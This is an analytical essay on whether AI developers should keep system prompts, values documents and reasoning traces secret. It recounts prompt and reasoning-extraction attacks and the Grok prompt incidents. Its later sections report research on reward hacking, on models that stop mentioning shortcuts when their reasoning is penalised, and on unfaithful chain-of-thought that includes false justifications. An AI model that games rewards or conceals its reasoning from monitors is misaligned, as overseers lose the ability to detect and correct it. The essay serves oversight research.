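Secrets that a model has to read or learn tend to come out, sometimes within days. A user recovered the text that Anthropic had used to train Claude Opus 4.5 within about a week of the model's release, and in July 2026 people used thousands of accounts to extract reasoning that OpenAI had hidden. Classifier thresholds probably stay secret for longer, because the model doesn't know them and so can't reveal them, but hardly any dated evidence exists. A secret that lasts only a few weeks may still be worth keeping, depending on who learns it first and whether the developer can change it.

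### System prompts

A model must read its system prompt to follow it, so users can extract the prompt if they can get the model to repeat it. This happens often enough that OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, counts it among the ten main risks for applications built on language models. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* (2025) links to public collections of leaked prompts and to a copy of the prompt for OpenAI's Advanced Voice Mode.

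It is hard to calculate a leak rate from these collections because they record only the prompts that leaked, and nobody keeps a list of the ones that didn't. Once a prompt leaks, others can confirm it quickly. *LLM07*, by the security vendor LLM Armor, describes a case in which other people reproduced a leak and documented it publicly within hours. The leaked prompt included an instruction to keep the prompt secret.

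OWASP advises businesses that a system prompt "should not be considered a secret" or used as a security control. This seems to conflict with one of its examples of information to keep confidential, a $5,000 daily transaction limit in the prompt of a bank's chatbot. The advice is consistent if the bank moves the limit out of the prompt and enforces it in its payment software, because a customer who learns the limit still can't exceed it. When only the chatbot enforces the limit, a customer might persuade it to allow a larger payment without ever having seen the number. OWASP recommends putting such checks outside the model and never putting passwords in a prompt.

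OWASP also thinks attackers will almost certainly work out many of a prompt's restrictions by using the application and watching how it replies. Those restrictions can therefore become known even if the prompt's text never leaks. The exact wording may still help an attacker tailor a forgery to it, as HiddenLayer claimed, but a business can't count on keeping it secret.

### The document behind Claude Opus 4.5

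In late 2025 a user named Richard Weiss noticed that Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes produced a section called "soul_overview" that seemed too specific to be invented. He then recovered a long text about the model's character and values. WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Confirms ‘Soul Document’ Used to Train Claude 4.5 Opus Character* (2025) put it at 14,000 tokens and reported that Anthropic confirmed it one week after the model's launch. Anthropic had trained the model on the document rather than supplying it as a system prompt, and the model had apparently memorised much of it.

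Weiss had reason to doubt his discovery, since he was used to Claude models making up parts of their system prompts. He generated the text ten more times, and by his account (quoted in Willison, 2025), the only deviation was a dropped parenthetical. This is strong evidence that the model had memorised something, but weaker evidence that the text was accurate, because a model could memorise a garbled version and repeat it perfectly.

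Better evidence came from Amanda Askell of Anthropic, who confirmed that the text was based on a real document and that the company had trained Claude on it. Particle.news' *Anthropic Confirms Claude 4.5 ‘Soul’ Text Came From Internal Training Guide* reports her saying that such extractions may not be perfectly accurate but were largely faithful. Other users also recovered matching passages. Askell said Anthropic was still revising the document, and the company planned to release a fuller version.

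Anthropic published Claude's constitution on January 21, 2026, under a licence that lets anyone reuse it freely. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) reports that it ran to more than 35,000 tokens, so Weiss's copy was about 40% as long. Weiss may have failed to recover some of the text, and Anthropic may have added some later. Either way, anyone who relied on the leaked copy in late January would have had an incomplete guide to what Anthropic wanted from Claude.

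### Hidden reasoning

Developers hide raw reasoning from customers, but they often give customers an encrypted copy of it. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains why in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026). The company's servers don't always store a conversation, so the customer's software has to send it back with each new request, including the encrypted reasoning, which the customer can't read but the company's models can.

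Green told the companies in May 2026 that customers could reuse these boxes outside the conversation they came from. He says they didn't acknowledge any security implications. In August, Alexander Panfilov and colleagues reported in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* that they had recovered hidden reasoning from models made by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They decoded 315,320 blocks of reasoning that other people had posted online in records of their work with AI agents, and found 182 credentials, such as passwords and API keys.

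Others had extracted hidden reasoning before the paper came out. Johnson's (2026) *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* reports that OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 1. On July 24 and 25 it saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users. By July 28, when OpenAI says it fully disrupted the campaign, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000. OpenAI blamed a "core cluster" of the activity on people working for Moonshot AI, a Chinese competitor, but published no technical evidence for that. The attackers got the models to reproduce the reasoning and, as OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* stresses, didn't break the company's encryption or get into stored conversations.

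OpenAI began hiding raw reasoning in September 2024, and somebody started extracting it in bulk at most about 22 months later. The extraction may have started earlier, because a developer knows only when it first detected an extraction. In a joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) list the extraction of reasoning among Chinese AI companies' advanced tactics and trace the companies' campaigns as a whole back to at least late 2024, but they don't date the first theft of hidden reasoning.

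An attacker can also get part of the benefit without recovering any hidden text. Panfilov and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers used a model's visible answers and summaries to write plausible reasoning to match. A small model trained on this substitute reasoning scored 76.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 68.4% for one trained on the answers alone.

### Have the companies fixed it?

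All three companies acknowledged Panfilov and colleagues' report, and by August the attack it described no longer worked. That same month, the security firm Xint found another way to recover reasoning from OpenAI's models, which the fix for the first attack didn't cover. OpenAI closed this second weakness on October 23, more than seven weeks after Xint found it, and paid the firm $6,000 (Mascellino, 2026, *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers*).

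OpenAI has since reported a large improvement. Its *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on November 20, compares two of its models on internal tests of attempts to extract reasoning. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, gives the success rates as 54.0% for GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The rate for GPT-6 Astra was high even though the model came out in September, after the August fix.

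A rate of 0.2% would help much more against distillation than against jailbreaks. If it applied independently to every attempt, the 16,000 prompts OpenAI saw over two days in July would yield about 32 traces, compared with 8,640 at a rate of 54%. A company that wanted 10,000 traces to train a model would need about five million attempts, which would give OpenAI many chances to notice. But a jailbreaker who wants to see how the model reasons about one kind of request may need only a few traces, at about 500 attempts each. That would be expensive and risky, but it might still be feasible for someone with many accounts.

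The 0.2% figure calls for some caution because a company can test only the attacks its staff have thought of, and the developers of the August fix evidently hadn't anticipated Xint's. Panfilov and colleagues also think there is a limit to what any fix can achieve. A model has to read its earlier reasoning to continue from it, so unless it can resist every attempt to make it repeat that reasoning, the text is at best "semi-hidden". A company could keep the reasoning on its own servers, which would take the locked box away from customers but cost more in storage. It could also delete the reasoning after every answer, but the model would then have to produce its next answer without it.

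### What a developer can change after a leak

Secrecy is worth more if the developer can replace a secret before attackers have made much use of it, as in Swire's model. The secrets discussed here differ a great deal in how easily a developer can do this.

| Secret | Evidence on how long it lasts | What the developer can do after a leak |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Many have leaked, but there is no reliable average | Rewrite it within minutes, though users may recover the new one the same way |
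| Values trained into a model | About a week for Claude Opus 4.5 | Publish the document, or train another model |
| Raw reasoning | At most 22 months at OpenAI before extraction in bulk | Block the method, but not recall the copies |
| Classifier thresholds and triggers | Very little public evidence | Change them, within limits |

Thresholds and triggers are the easiest to defend, because the main model has no text to recite and the developer can move a threshold or retrain a fairly small classifier after a leak. The lack of reported leaks is only weak evidence that thresholds and triggers have stayed secret, because an attacker who knows a threshold has good reason to keep quiet.

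A model's values are hard to replace once they become public. Anthropic couldn't remove the document from Claude Opus 4.5 by deleting a file, because training had already shaped the model. It could have trained a new model on different values, but it would make no sense to give up good values because somebody had read them. Most of them would carry over to the next model, and whatever attackers had learned about them would still apply.

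Leaked reasoning falls somewhere in between. A developer can stop further extraction, as OpenAI did in July, but the attackers keep what they already have. If they wanted examples of how a model's reasoning sounds, those stay useful until a new model reasons differently. Similarly, users whose credentials were in the decoded blocks could cancel a leaked API key, but the blocks also contained postal addresses, which are much harder to change.

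### Is a short-lived secret worth keeping?

Supporters of withholding can accept all this and still say that a few weeks of secrecy are better than none. Suppose a developer releases a new model every 12 weeks and attackers need four weeks to discover a secret about it. If each model has a new secret, attackers don't know the current one for a third of the year, which is decent protection for little effort. If the same secret carries over from model to model, as values mostly do, it stays hidden only for the first four weeks, or about 8% of the first year.

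Imperfect secrecy also stops people who won't make the effort to get around it. The July campaign involved thousands of accounts, which someone merely curious about getting around a refusal doesn't have. This protection matters less once someone publishes a working method or a copy of the secret, and for any attack that doesn't require seeing the target's reasoning.

Leaked copies can mislead attackers too. Weiss knew that Claude models sometimes invented parts of their own instructions, and an attacker who tries to exploit an invented rule will waste some queries. But attackers can usually test whether a rule is real, so this probably slows them only a little.

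### Who finds out first

Attackers can often use a leaked document before people with honest purposes can, because they don't need to know whether it is authentic. Willison saw Weiss's text before Anthropic had confirmed it, and didn't write about it for that reason. A researcher who wanted to compare Claude's behaviour with its intended values would have had to be just as careful. An attacker could have tried the text immediately and lost little time if it was fake. Confirmation came within days only because Askell chose to give it.

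The delay was longer for hidden reasoning. OpenAI disclosed the July campaign on September 30, about 13 weeks after it first noticed the activity. Companies often have to keep quiet about a weakness until they have fixed it. Green's public post in May gives some reason for this caution, because the campaign began about a month later, though the timing doesn't prove that the attackers learned anything from the post. But the post also warned the companies, giving them a chance to fix the problem before the campaign began.

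In the meantime, people who had shared records of their work with AI agents could delete a password from the visible conversation, but they couldn't check the encrypted reasoning. In records from real users, Panfilov and colleagues found 704 distinct pieces of private information in the hidden reasoning, 64 of which appeared nowhere in the visible text. Sometimes the user had asked the agent to clean up the conversation, and the model had listed in its reasoning what it needed to remove. Those users would have been safer if the company had let them read the reasoning from the start, so they could see the problem, or had never given them a copy.

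Delaying publication is harder to justify on security grounds for a values document. Attackers could have had a largely faithful copy of Claude Opus 4.5's about a week after the model's release, while critics waited about eight weeks for an official version. Anthropic had a fair reason to wait, since it was still revising the document, but the delay can't have kept much from attackers.

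## What does secrecy cost those who check on developers?

Secrecy hinders outside checkers most when it covers a model's values, because they can't test a model against promises they haven't read. Hiding a model's reasoning also hinders them, though probably less than it seems, since the reasoning a model writes often leaves out what drove its answer. But publication doesn't guarantee good behaviour. xAI began publishing the instructions for its chatbot Grok in May 2025, and in July Grok made antisemitic remarks after old instructions accidentally came back into use.

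### A promise needs a test

A parent can read in a values document that a model takes special care with children, but can't tell from the document whether it does. Chan argues for adherence reports because of this gap. He thinks a published document could help parents choose a model and give users a standard to cite in complaints, but that these benefits are likely only if the public has evidence that the model follows the document. Without that evidence, people may trust a model that doesn't follow its document or avoid one that does. A developer could also respond to criticism by rewriting the document without changing the model.

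Chan wants developers to publish test results for everything in the document, results from real use after release, and a record of serious breaches. He also wants them to explain how they get the model to follow the document, including who is responsible and what stops an employee from changing the system prompt without permission. He points out that existing tests can miss failures that appear only in very long conversations, and that a user may not notice that a model has manipulated her.

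Even a full report with a perfect score couldn't rule out that a developer had secretly trained its model to serve somebody's interests, because the developer wouldn't list that aim among the model's values. Readers may also not know how good a score of 95% is, or whether 98% is meaningfully better.

### What researchers found in public documents

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Sleight and colleagues looked for situations in which a developer's rules conflict. They had models write requests that set two values against each other. In one, a user wants an exciting story about two 14-year-olds who shoplift, with no moral lesson. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered, and another model scored from 0 to 6 how strongly each answer favoured each value. The researchers measured disagreement by how widely the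 scores varied. Of more than 300,000 requests, over 70,000 produced substantial disagreement across most of the models.

The researchers then compared the answers of five OpenAI models with the Model Spec. Three models from different companies judged each answer, and an answer failed if at least two of them found it non-compliant or ambiguous.

| Result for the five OpenAI models | Random requests | Requests on which the five disagreed strongly |
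|---|---|---|
| All five passed | 76.1% | 17.9% |
| At least one failed | 23.9% | 82.1% |
| All five failed | 1.1% | 5.1% |

The last row matters most because if five models give quite different answers and every one breaks the rules, perhaps no answer could have followed them. Zhang and colleagues found this with requests for risky information that had a legitimate research use. Answering broke a safety principle, and refusing broke the instruction to assume good intentions. In another case, all five models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues thought this conflicted with the Spec's tobacco example, in which the model writes the business plan without moralising, though OpenAI could reply that its rules on factual accuracy justified the refusal.

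The judges often disagreed. One flagged 48.1% of answers as problematic, and the other two flagged about 36%. Their agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of the disagreement probably came from the Spec's wording. For example, the judges split over a science curriculum for home-schooled children that left out evolution but included nothing false, because the Spec didn't make clear whether an omission counts as inaccuracy.

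Several of the researchers were affiliated with Anthropic, and five of the twelve models were Claude models. But the researchers could check only OpenAI's models in this way because, they explained, OpenAI's was "the only detailed model spec publicly available" at the time. OpenAI's contradictions were exposed because it had published more than its competitors. A company that wants to avoid embarrassment could wrongly conclude that it should publish less.

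Hiding the Spec would have prevented the comparison with OpenAI's promises, but it would barely have hindered an attacker looking for weak spots. The requests on which models disagree might interest an attacker too, and finding them requires only the models' answers.

In the month after that study appeared, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025) criticised Anthropic for not publicly committing to share updates to its constitution. Anthropic published the new constitution in January 2026, and researchers could then test Claude against it.

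### Why the compliance scores differ

In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) tested developers against a minimal standard, that a company's model should follow the company's own rules as judged by the company's own model. They wrote 20 test prompts for each rule, 2,360 in all. Anthropic's models scored 81.6%, OpenAI's 75.9% and Google's 64%.

Google's score is hard to interpret because the rules came from Sparrow, a research chatbot from 2022, and Chan says it is unclear whether they still apply to Google DeepMind's models. Google may have been scored on promises it no longer makes. Without a current document, neither Google nor its critics can show whether it has kept its promises.

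Some low scores reflected badly worded rules. OpenAI's Spec required models to try to prevent imminent harm, but also to give only generic advice and disclaim expertise. Models that explained how to perform CPR therefore failed, although CPR could save a life. OpenAI could use this finding to fix the wording, but it also means a model can lose marks for doing the right thing.

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) explains how OpenAI calculated its own compliance scores, including the 72% for GPT-4o. The tests used 596 prompts covering 225 specific requirements. In one, a business tells the model to answer only with a single haiku, and a user asks for three. Another model graded each answer from 1 to 7, and only a 6 or 7 counted as compliant. Guo and Wolfe caution that the absolute scores "should not be taken too seriously", because the tests aren't weighted by importance or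 by how people use the models. The prompts were also simple and didn't try to trick the model.

In November 2026, an outside study by Rhodes and Singer (2026) in *BMMS* reported that GPT-4o failed 70.7% of the "hard constraints" that applied to it in OpenAI's Spec, while two Claude models failed 0.0% and 9.1% of the ones in Anthropic's constitution.

In these figures, a "hard" constraint is one that the document words as a strict requirement, which needn't make it especially important. Rhodes and Singer also left out 88 rules because testing them would have meant asking for prohibited content, and models tend to follow those rules most reliably. The 70.7% therefore doesn't mean that GPT-4o helped with most requests for weapons.

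They also tested each rule four times, with a direct request, a realistic scenario, a borderline case and an attempt to pressure the model. Counted by test instead of by rule, GPT-4o's failure rate was 36.2%, much closer to the 28% implied by OpenAI's own score. The harder tests could explain the remaining difference. GPT-4o is also an old model, and OpenAI has changed the Spec since training it.

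The comparison with Claude is weaker still. The two companies' documents aren't equally demanding, and after allowing for this, Rhodes and Singer found no clear advantage for a model tested on its own developer's rules. Their main judge was Claude Opus 4.5, which might have favoured other Claude models. With two other judges, the models stayed in the same order, but one model's overall score varied by as much as 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1.

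Outsiders can have this argument about GPT-4o only because OpenAI published the Spec. They can see which rules a study included and how it counted failures, and judge whether a rule made sense. If OpenAI had published only the 72% figure, outsiders could only have accepted or ignored it.

Rhodes and Singer also found that it is easier to test AI models against developers' documents than against laws. They collected 1,003 obligations from 11 documents and asked whether a model could keep or break each one in a single response or action. It could for 68.0% of the obligations in OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents, but for only 25.4% of those in the financial conduct rules they examined. Laws mostly bind companies, even when they concern what a chatbot tells people. If developers stopped publishing values documents, auditors couldn't easily use regulations instead.

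### Grok's hidden and published instructions

The Grok incidents show what can go wrong when outsiders can't see a chatbot's instructions, but also that seeing them may not help much.

For several hours on May 14, 2025, Grok mentioned "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations on X, including one in which a baseball podcast had asked about a player's statistics. Two days later, xAI said that somebody had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. on May 14, telling it to give a specific response on a political topic. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation, and Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that the person had got around xAI's review process.

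Users noticed because the replies were absurd. An instruction to lean slightly to one side on a political question might have gone unnoticed for months. Grok had already briefly censored some sources in February, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change then too, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).

xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts so that the public could comment on every change, to add checks on employees, and to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. Publication soon gave critics something specific to discuss. On July 8, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*, reported on criticism of a new instruction to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased. Users could now argue about the instruction itself and didn't have to guess at it from Grok's answers.

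But the night before, at about 11 p.m. Pacific time, xAI had released a software update that caused far worse behaviour, including the antisemitic posts. xAI's owner, Elon Musk, first said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". The company later blamed old instructions that the update had unexpectedly restored, which stayed active for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. Chan describes the cause as an unauthorised change to the prompt, but xAI says it was a faulty update. The unauthorised edit was in May.

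Publishing the prompt couldn't have prevented this if the old instructions entered through other code, as xAI's account suggests. Anyone who checked the public copy would have been reading different instructions from the ones Grok was following. Chan suggests having the hardware that runs the model sign a statement of which prompt it is using. Outsiders could then check that this prompt matches the published one, though the extra step might slow the model down.

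Someone reading Grok's instructions might not have spotted the ones that led it to praise Hitler. Willison (2025) quotes three of them. One told Grok not to fear offending "people who are politically correct", another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and keep things engaging. A critic could easily have read the last two without expecting praise for Hitler. To identify the cause, xAI had to run the model and experiment with the instructions.

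A third problem that July was that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's posts first when users asked for its opinion on a controversial subject. Its instructions didn't tell it to do this. According to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025), xAI explained that the model had inferred it should agree with xAI or Musk. The habit would be visible in a list of the model's searches but not in a published prompt. xAI changed the prompt after users complained.

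The case for publishing system prompts is therefore fairly modest. Publication lets outsiders criticise the instructions and makes a political edit harder to hide, but it doesn't show what an instruction will do or prove that the model is following the published version. Chan adds that the risk framework xAI published in August 2025 still described no measures against unauthorised changes to the prompt.

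### Moving users to another model

A developer can also change the responses users get by sending their messages to a different model. In September 2025, ChatGPT subscribers complained that OpenAI was moving some emotional or sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to another model without telling them at the time. OpenAI had announced earlier that month that it would begin sending conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, but users couldn't tell from the announcement which model had just answered them.

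Ahmed and colleagues also cite audits finding that companies may serve compressed versions of a model without disclosing it. Compression makes a model cheaper to run but can change its answers. In both cases, outside tests become less reliable. A researcher may not know which model she has tested, and a user learns little from a finding that a model follows 89% of its rules if an unannounced substitute answers his most sensitive questions.

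OpenAI had a good reason to treat people in distress differently, and announcing the exact signs that trigger a switch between models could help people avoid the switch. But a developer can disclose which model answered without disclosing the trigger. Anthropic's API already does this when a fallback model answers after another model refuses. Honest users then know which model wrote the answer they are reading. Attackers learn that something about the request caused a switch, but they could often guess that from the change in style.

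### Hidden reasoning and outside testing

Some researchers complained about OpenAI's secrecy as soon as it released o1. Marco Figueroa, who managed bug bounty programmes for generative AI at Mozilla, received one of the company's warnings about probing the model's reasoning and said it hindered his safety research. He couldn't read the reasoning, and he risked losing his account if he tried.

OpenAI's own research shows what outsiders were missing without access to reasoning traces. *CoT Monitoring*, a paper from March 2025, describes using one model to read another's traces to catch *reward hacking*, which means earning a high score in training through a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended, such as altering a test so that faulty code passes. Reading the reasoning could be far more effective than looking only at the model's actions and answers. GPT-4o could monitor o3-mini this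 way despite being the weaker model, so an outside group with access to the traces could do the same without a frontier model of its own.

Developers answer that traces kept from users can stay uncensored, which makes them better for monitoring. Google has since published some of the best evidence for part of this argument.

### A penalty on written reasoning

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% rarer in its reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its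 solutions became 26% more common.

Suppose those signs accurately track the number of shortcuts, so that 100 at the start became 126 at the end. A monitor that caught only the shortcuts the model mentioned would have found about 89 at the start and 80 at the end. This is dangerous because Google would have seen a drop of about a tenth when shortcuts had actually increased by about a quarter.

The run was small, and Google didn't use it for any production model. But Google also looked at a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, and mentions of shortcuts continued at roughly the same rate. The penalty therefore probably caused the mentions to stop in the first run.

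Google's finding supports the claim that developers shouldn't train a model's reasoning to look good. It is much weaker evidence that they should hide that reasoning from users. The developers' argument for hiding it also assumes that users would complain about ugly traces and that the company would give in, and Google's experiment tested neither assumption. A company could show the traces and leave them unchanged despite complaints.

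Google's documentation offered customers only summaries of the traces, but hiding the traces also didn't stop the penalty from accidentally reaching the reasoning. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* discusses a similar error at Anthropic, which exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the reward signal in about 8% of training episodes. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time.

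Redwood, an AI safety research organisation, thinks Anthropic could probably have caught this error by inspecting 100 random examples of the reward process's inputs. The error affected 8% of episodes, so the chance that 100 random episodes would include none of them is about one in 4,000. But the same check would have had at most a 1% chance of finding an earlier error, which affected fewer than 0.01% of episodes in Opus 4.6.

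Redwood could make this criticism because Anthropic had reported the errors, and it praised the company for doing so. Such a report helps people who check on developers judge how far to trust later claims about monitoring, and it is of almost no use to a jailbreaker. Much of what outside checkers need to know about reasoning traces may be of equally little use to jailbreakers, and a developer could publish it without showing anyone the traces.

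### Does the reasoning show why a model answered?

Showing people a model's reasoning helps them check the model only if the reasoning is *faithful*, meaning that it reflects what led to the answer. Anthropic tested this in 2025 by adding hints to multiple-choice questions and checking whether models that used a hint mentioned it in their reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

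Some hints should have been especially worth mentioning, such as those in which the prompt told the model that it had gained unauthorised access to the answer. Claude mentioned this type 41% of the time and R1 only 19%. Unfaithful traces were on average substantially longer than faithful ones, so a reader couldn't have taken length as a sign of honesty.

Anthropic also trained models in settings that rewarded them for following hints to wrong answers. The models learned to follow the hints more than 99% of the time, but in most of the settings they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. They often wrote a false justification for the wrong answer.

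Anthropic acknowledged that these tests were somewhat artificial. The questions were easy enough that the models didn't need to write out their reasoning. Omitting an important step may be harder when a model can't solve the problem without writing that step down, so traces from long, difficult tasks may be more faithful than the ones in these tests. The models tested are also old now.

OpenAI reported more encouraging results in 2026 on a different question, whether models can control what they write in their reasoning when asked. It told 13 models, for example, to reason only in lowercase letters or to avoid certain words. The models succeeded between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time, and did only slightly better when told they were being monitored. A model that can't keep a word out of its reasoning on request would probably struggle to hide a plan there. But OpenAI warns that following such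 instructions is only a proxy for deliberate concealment, and it doesn't know whether the inability will last. Cheng reported in October 2026 that Gemini 3.1 Pro had much stronger control over its reasoning than other models, and that nobody had known this at its release because the test didn't exist yet.

The hint experiments suggest that a model can also leave things out without meaning to conceal them. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports on newer research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong.

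Unfaithful reasoning reduces the benefit of showing traces more than it reduces the risk. A checker needs a true account of why a model gave an answer, while an attacker who wants to imitate the model's style needs only a typical one. Ye and colleagues found that forgeries with absurd arguments worked about as well as those with plausible ones. The summaries that closed developers now show are even further removed from the model's actual reasoning, because a second model writes them from a trace that may already have left something out.

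Raw traces are still useful to researchers. A trace that mentions a shortcut is good evidence that the model took one, though the lack of a mention proves little. By searching thousands of traces, researchers can find problems that no one would find from the answers, such as o1's invented policy on study plans. An ordinary user who reads one trace to decide whether to believe one answer gets much less from it, and may be misled by a long, sensible explanation. This is a fairly good reason to give raw traces to evaluators before giving them to everyone.

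### Trust and trustworthiness

xAI hoped that publishing Grok's prompts would build public trust in Grok, according to Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts*. Whether it succeeded is unknown, and there seems to be no good measurement of how publishing a system prompt or a values document affects public trust in an AI developer. The compliance studies measured models, and the refusal studies measured whether people liked a reply.

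More trust wouldn't necessarily be an improvement, because people's trust in a developer may not match how trustworthy it is. A well-written values document can increase trust in a model even if the model doesn't follow it. The company that looked most carefully for failures can also lose trust by honestly reporting one.

Suppose 100 people are deciding whether to rely on two models, one that follows its published rules 95% of the time and one that does so 60% of the time. At first, 50 people trust each model. Both developers then publish impressive documents, and the number rises to 70 for each, so 20 more people now rely on the worse model. If both developers then publish honest adherence reports, perhaps 80 people will trust the better model and 30 the worse one. Total trust has fallen from 140 to 110, but people are judging the models much more accurately. Researchers who measured only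 whether the public trusted AI companies more would count those reports as a failure.
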